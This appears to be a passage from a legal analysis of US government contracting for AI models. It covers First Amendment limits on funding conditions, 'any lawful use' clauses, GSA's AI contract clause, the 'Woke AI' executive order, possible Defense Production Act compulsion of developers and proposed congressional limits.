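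A developer can challenge such a demand under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. The government may not offer a benefit on terms that require giving up a constitutional right, even when nobody is entitled to the benefit. The developer does not have to show that any official was hostile to it, and it can sue before it has refused anything. Courts can also scrutinise a general rule about speech more strictly than a single punishment. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), the Supreme Court considered a law that stopped federal employees from taking payment for speeches and articles, including ones unrelated to their jobs. The Court ruled for the ordinary civil servants who had sued, holding that the government needed a stronger justification than it would for dismissing one employee, because the ban discouraged a huge number of people from speaking before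 any of them had spoken.

The doctrine helps a developer only if the condition burdens a right. A developer that objects to a contract term has to explain how the term restricts what it may say, not just what it may sell.

### Defining a programme and controlling speech outside it

Two Supreme Court decisions about grants define most of the law. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court considered regulations on clinics that received government money for family planning. The regulations barred staff on the funded projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one, and required clinics to keep any abortion-related work physically and financially separate. The Court upheld them by five votes to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the government had chosen to pay for one service and not another, and that the clinics could still discuss abortion outside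 the funded project.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had offered money for fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but only to organisations with a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that adopting such a policy would make it harder to work with sex workers, among the people they most needed to reach. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may set conditions that define what it is paying for, but may not use the money to regulate speech outside the programme. The requirement did regulate such speech, he reasoned, because an organisation cannot sincerely profess a belief while spending federal funds and disown it the rest of the time.

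Roberts admitted this line is hard to draw, because officials can always describe a programme so broadly that it includes the condition. The decisions still give a workable test for AI contracts. An agency that buys a model for its own use has at least as good a claim to specify the product as the government had in *Rust*, but it has no such claim over what the developer publishes or tells other customers.

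Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in the 2013 case, arguing that the government may prefer partners who believe in its programme. Some defenders of the Department of War argue similarly that an AI supplier with moral objections to its customer's work is a poor choice for that work. Under the 2013 ruling, the Department can act on this concern only by considering what the supplier will deliver, and cannot require the supplier to agree with it.

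In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the case about military recruiters at law schools, the Court held that a funding condition cannot be unconstitutional if Congress could have imposed the same requirement directly. A developer that challenges a contract term therefore has to show that the government could not have ordered it to comply. The Defense Production Act is relevant even when nobody has invoked it, because it lets the government compel some sales.

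### "Any lawful use" as a general rule

In his strategy memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth wrote that the Department must use "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He also ordered the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July.

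The second instruction looks lawful because it governs what the Department may do with a product it has paid for. A developer that signed could keep its usage policy for every other customer, leave it on its website and continue to tell newspapers that surveillance law is too weak. The clinics in *Rust* kept much the same freedom, and they had a stronger claim because the regulations in that case restricted what doctors said to patients.

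Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), though severe critics of the Department, accepted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that if the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's restrictions it could "simply decline to renew the contract". Their concession carries some weight because Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

The first instruction is vaguer. "Models free from usage policy constraints" probably means free from constraints on the Department. If officials read it to exclude any developer that restricts military use for anyone, they would be using federal contracts to change how a company deals with its other customers. A demand that Anthropic delete its published objection to mass surveillance, or announce that it agreed with the Department, would plainly violate the 2013 decision. A demand that it drop the surveillance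 clause from its contracts with private customers is harder to classify. It would reach well beyond the purchase, but the First Amendment might not cover a contract clause if the clause counts as conduct rather than speech.

The General Services Administration (GSA) proposed broader terms for civilian agencies. Its first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Permission to use a model for anything lawful has little effect if the model refuses. Hegseth's wording did not address this problem, but GSA's draft provided that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". The next sentence stated that this did not require retraining the model or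 altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

The two sentences fit together awkwardly. A developer can waive a usage policy or switch off a filter that screens requests, and both would count as discretionary policies. But many refusals come from training, and the developer can't reliably remove those without changing the weights. GSA seems to have wanted vendors to remove every restriction they easily could. That would have made the draft easier to defend in court, because it left the developer's choices about the model itself untouched.

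Another provision of the draft let an agency and a vendor agree, at the time of an order, to revise the paragraph containing the licence and the ban on refusals. An agency that had no objection to a surveillance restriction could therefore have accepted one.

After industry objected, GSA revised the clause in June to limit the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The final version took effect on 19 October. It takes precedence over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. How much of a usage policy it overrides depends on what the contract lets the agency do. For example, if an agency buys a model to summarise public comments, the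 clause would not override a ban on using the model for autonomous weapons, because the ban does not conflict with the contract.

On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told all the national security agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which their missions depend. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. These are requirements for a product, and it seems reasonable that an army could insist on them.

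Read literally, they would not have excluded Anthropic's two restrictions, which were purely contractual. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* nevertheless interpreted the memorandum, mainly because of its rule on ending contracts, as an attempt to prevent another dispute like Anthropic's.

The doubtful part is the rule that agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. It also covers subcontractors. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time where national security requires them, but its head must report each one to two White House advisers. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicted that the memorandum's policies would become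 contract requirements.

The rule does not limit "conduct" to work under a government contract. An agency could lawfully consider a supplier's habit of disabling software mid-job, but considering interviews or support for AI regulation would do what the Court forbade in 2013. A court would probably let the rule stand until an agency used it against such speech, since most of the policies concern how systems perform. The company would then again have to prove that officials had acted because of its speech.

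### "Woke AI" and the disclosure of model specifications

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is a better target for a First Amendment challenge than the "any lawful use" clause, because it concerns what a model tells its users rather than what the government does with the model. The order, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first is truth-seeking, which means accuracy about facts and honesty about uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion.

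Trump also wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market, and he presented the order as a rule for federal buying. At least on paper, that makes it the kind of condition *Rust* allows. An agency buying a chatbot for its staff can ask for accurate answers, just as it can ask a publisher for an accurate atlas.

Developers can meet the neutrality principle largely through disclosure. The order directed the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, "specifications", evaluations or similar documents. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. A published constitution is the kind of specification the order covers.

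The office's guidance followed in December 2025, as memorandum M-26-04. At a minimum, agencies must obtain four things from a vendor:

- its acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer built and tested the product
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

Agencies that want more than the minimum can ask about post-training, system prompts, tests for bias and the controls available to a customer. The guidance discourages them from demanding sensitive technical data such as weights. A model specification is not on the minimum list, so a developer does not have to write one. If the developer already has one, an agency could reasonably ask for it as an explanation of how the model was trained.

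These disclosures look lawful, because a buyer may ask what it is buying and a vendor that wants to keep its methods private can sell to somebody else. In its March draft, GSA asked mostly for documents that vendors already had and promised to keep confidential ones private. Its June revision protected source code, weights and trade secrets. The main risk to a developer is that another agency might use the document against it. Openness about training helps a vendor under the executive order, but on the D.C. Circuit majority's reading of § 4713, it is evidence that the vendor manipulates its product.

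The ban on encoding ideological judgements is more doubtful, because most developers sell roughly the same model to everyone. The clinics in *Rust* could still discuss abortion in a separate programme. A developer that can afford to build a government version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, can do something similar. A small company with only one model would also have to change the answers its private customers receive. If training is expression, which courts have not settled, that company could reasonably argue that the government was using its purchases to control what the company says to other customers.

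A vague funding standard can survive a constitutional challenge. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), performance artists challenged a law that told the Endowment to consider "decency" when it awarded grants. The Court upheld the law 8–1. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that imprecise standards do less constitutional harm when the government is paying for art than when it is regulating citizens. But she left room for a challenge if officials used such a standard to penalise particular viewpoints. An agency would invite that challenge if it failed one AI model for praising diversity programmes and passed another for denouncing them.

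GSA has already removed most of the contentious language from its AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*), and the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the main complaints. The clause that took effect in October mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It instead requires the contractor to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to give accurate and objective answers to factual questions. This requirement is much easier to defend, but the executive order still contains the old principles, and another agency could copy them into its contracts.

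The government also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and to suspend a model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the vendor fixed the problem. An official could quietly use these powers to punish a critic by finding that the critic's model had failed a test. The clause would not authorise that, and the developer could bring a retaliation claim, but it would need evidence that the test was a pretext. Public posts made pretext easy for Anthropic to show, but a benchmark score would give a developer very little evidence of it.

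Another provision gives contractors seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", which suggests that GSA values some of these safeguards.

Hegseth's January memorandum has a narrower rule on ideology than the executive order does. It bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". A refusal to pick a target is not a false statement, so the usage clause gives the Department a better basis for objecting to refusals than the rule on ideology does.

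### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

A developer can escape every demand described so far by giving up federal work. Hegseth's alternative threat on 24 February, to use the Defense Production Act of 1950, would have removed that choice. Under the Act's first title, the President may require any company he finds capable to accept and perform contracts that he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defence, and to put them ahead of its other orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison or a $10,000 fine. The Act also protects a company from damages claims by customers whose orders it delays in order to comply.

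The Department mostly uses this power to make manufacturers fill its orders first. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so anyone who receives an unusual order should first check that the power behind it is in force. The government cannot use the Act to seize a company or its property, because Congress let the original requisitioning power expire in 1953.

An order for Claude as Anthropic already sells it would be fairly conventional. The company supplies the model and can perform the contract, and the Department would pay. The dispute would be about whether the order could remove a restriction on use, which the Act does not say. Commerce Department regulations let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", provided the supplier does not discriminate among customers. Anthropic could argue that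 a usage policy is such a term because every customer accepts one. The government would answer that the phrase covers terms such as price and credit, and that a seller does not normally supervise what a buyer does with the goods.

Both readings are plausible. Either way, the regulation is not very secure protection, because the Commerce Department wrote it and can change it. If it did, a court would have to decide whether Congress meant the power to prioritise orders to include the power to rewrite their terms. The history of the Act favours the developer, but the Act's broad wording favours the government.

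The First Amendment would add little to the developer's case. Forcing Anthropic to drop a contractual limit would not make anyone at the company write or say anything. The Department could use the same model in more ways, and Anthropic could keep denouncing those uses. *FAIR* nearly settles the question, because the law schools were in much the same position.

If the government forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, people at the company would have to decide how the new model should respond, write or select examples that teach it to respond that way, and test whether the training had worked. They might also have to write a second constitution that contradicted the first.

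The statutory argument for such an order is also weaker. Under the same Commerce regulations, a supplier can reject an order for an item or service it does not supply, and a version of Claude without its safety training arguably fits that description. The government could point to March 2020, when President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators, which the company had never sold. But General Motors had already arranged to build them with an established manufacturer and did not fight the order in court, so the episode does not show how far the power extends over an unwilling company.

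The closest dispute about compelled programming ended without a ruling on the constitutional question. In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple would have had to write software that disabled the phone's limit on passcode guesses. Apple objected that the government would be compelling it to speak, relying partly on cases that treat computer code as expression. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help, and the Justice Department dropped the request.

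Apple's engineers would have written code that did one mechanical job and that the public would never read. Anthropic would have a better compelled speech argument if the government ordered it to change how Claude discusses surveillance, because the result would appear in sentences that people read. If the order concerned only whether a model can process a targeting image, Anthropic's argument would be about as weak as Apple's. A court might therefore accept the claim for some kinds of retraining but not others.

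A court that required the government to justify compelled expression would also ask why it needed to compel the work. The government can pay a willing developer to fine-tune a model, and under GSA's March draft it would have owned the result. It would have to explain why none of the "many other vendors" Hegseth had mentioned could do the job.

Endrias and Rozenshtein saw Hegseth's combination of threats as "the beginning of a partial nationalization of the AI industry". That phrase overstates an order to drop two contract clauses, but it fairly describes a power to make a developer train whatever model the Secretary wants.

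The Act also lets the government require companies to provide information. In October 2023 President Biden used this power to order companies building the most powerful AI models to report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A future president could try to reimpose the requirement and extend it to unpublished model specifications. Unlike a procurement question, such a demand would apply even to developers that don't sell to the government.

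### What Congress could change

An "any lawful use" clause permits whatever the law allows, so Congress can narrow it in every contract by tightening the law. In 2026 several senators tried to do this through the annual defence authorisation act, which sets policy for the Department.

In March, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill on the Department's use of AI. In June she expected it to go into the base text of the authorisation act, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. A similar bill introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would bar the Department from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, conduct domestic surveillance of Americans or deploy most fully autonomous weapons. Those limits would cover most of what Anthropic had asked for.

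The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the act was milder. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, found that its framework stressed human judgement and responsibility but largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, urging the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. An amendment from Senator Mark Kelly would write Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on human oversight of autonomous weapons, into law. Small Wars Journal reported that this would in effect override the President's June instruction to rewrite the directive. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the bill to the full Senate. Kelly and Senator Elissa Slotkin voted against it, partly because of the size of the Pentagon budget. Slotkin's office still claimed credit for the "first-ever guardrails" on the Department's use of AI in its *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the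 Armed Services Committee* (2026).

The full House had passed its own version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

These provisions would limit the Department's own use of AI, but they would not protect a supplier that wants stricter terms. If Congress banned AI surveillance of Americans, a developer could sign the "any lawful use" clause and still keep much of its surveillance restriction, because the Secretary could not negotiate away the ban. If Congress only required human judgement over autonomous weapons, a developer that wanted to keep its model out of them altogether would be no better off, because the Department could still refuse to buy from it.

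Writing the directive into law would matter because, as Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out, restrictions tied to Department policy can change whenever the Department changes the policy. A developer that accepts "any lawful use" because the current directive requires human oversight has no assurance that the directive will stay the same. If the requirement were a statute, the government would at least have to persuade Congress before changing it.

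A licence limited to lawful uses would still be hard to enforce. A developer might have a contract claim if the government used its model unlawfully, but Anthropic could not see how the Department was using Claude. It would depend on a leak, an inspector general or a congressional committee to learn of any unlawful use.

Congress has otherwise focused on learning more about the models. The Institute for Law & AI reported that the previous year's authorisation act required a standard framework for assessing the models the Department uses, with guidelines for buying new ones. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of senators proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors in October 2026. Better reporting could help a developer whose terms officials describe as a security risk, because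 it would provide a technical record to compare with the accusation.
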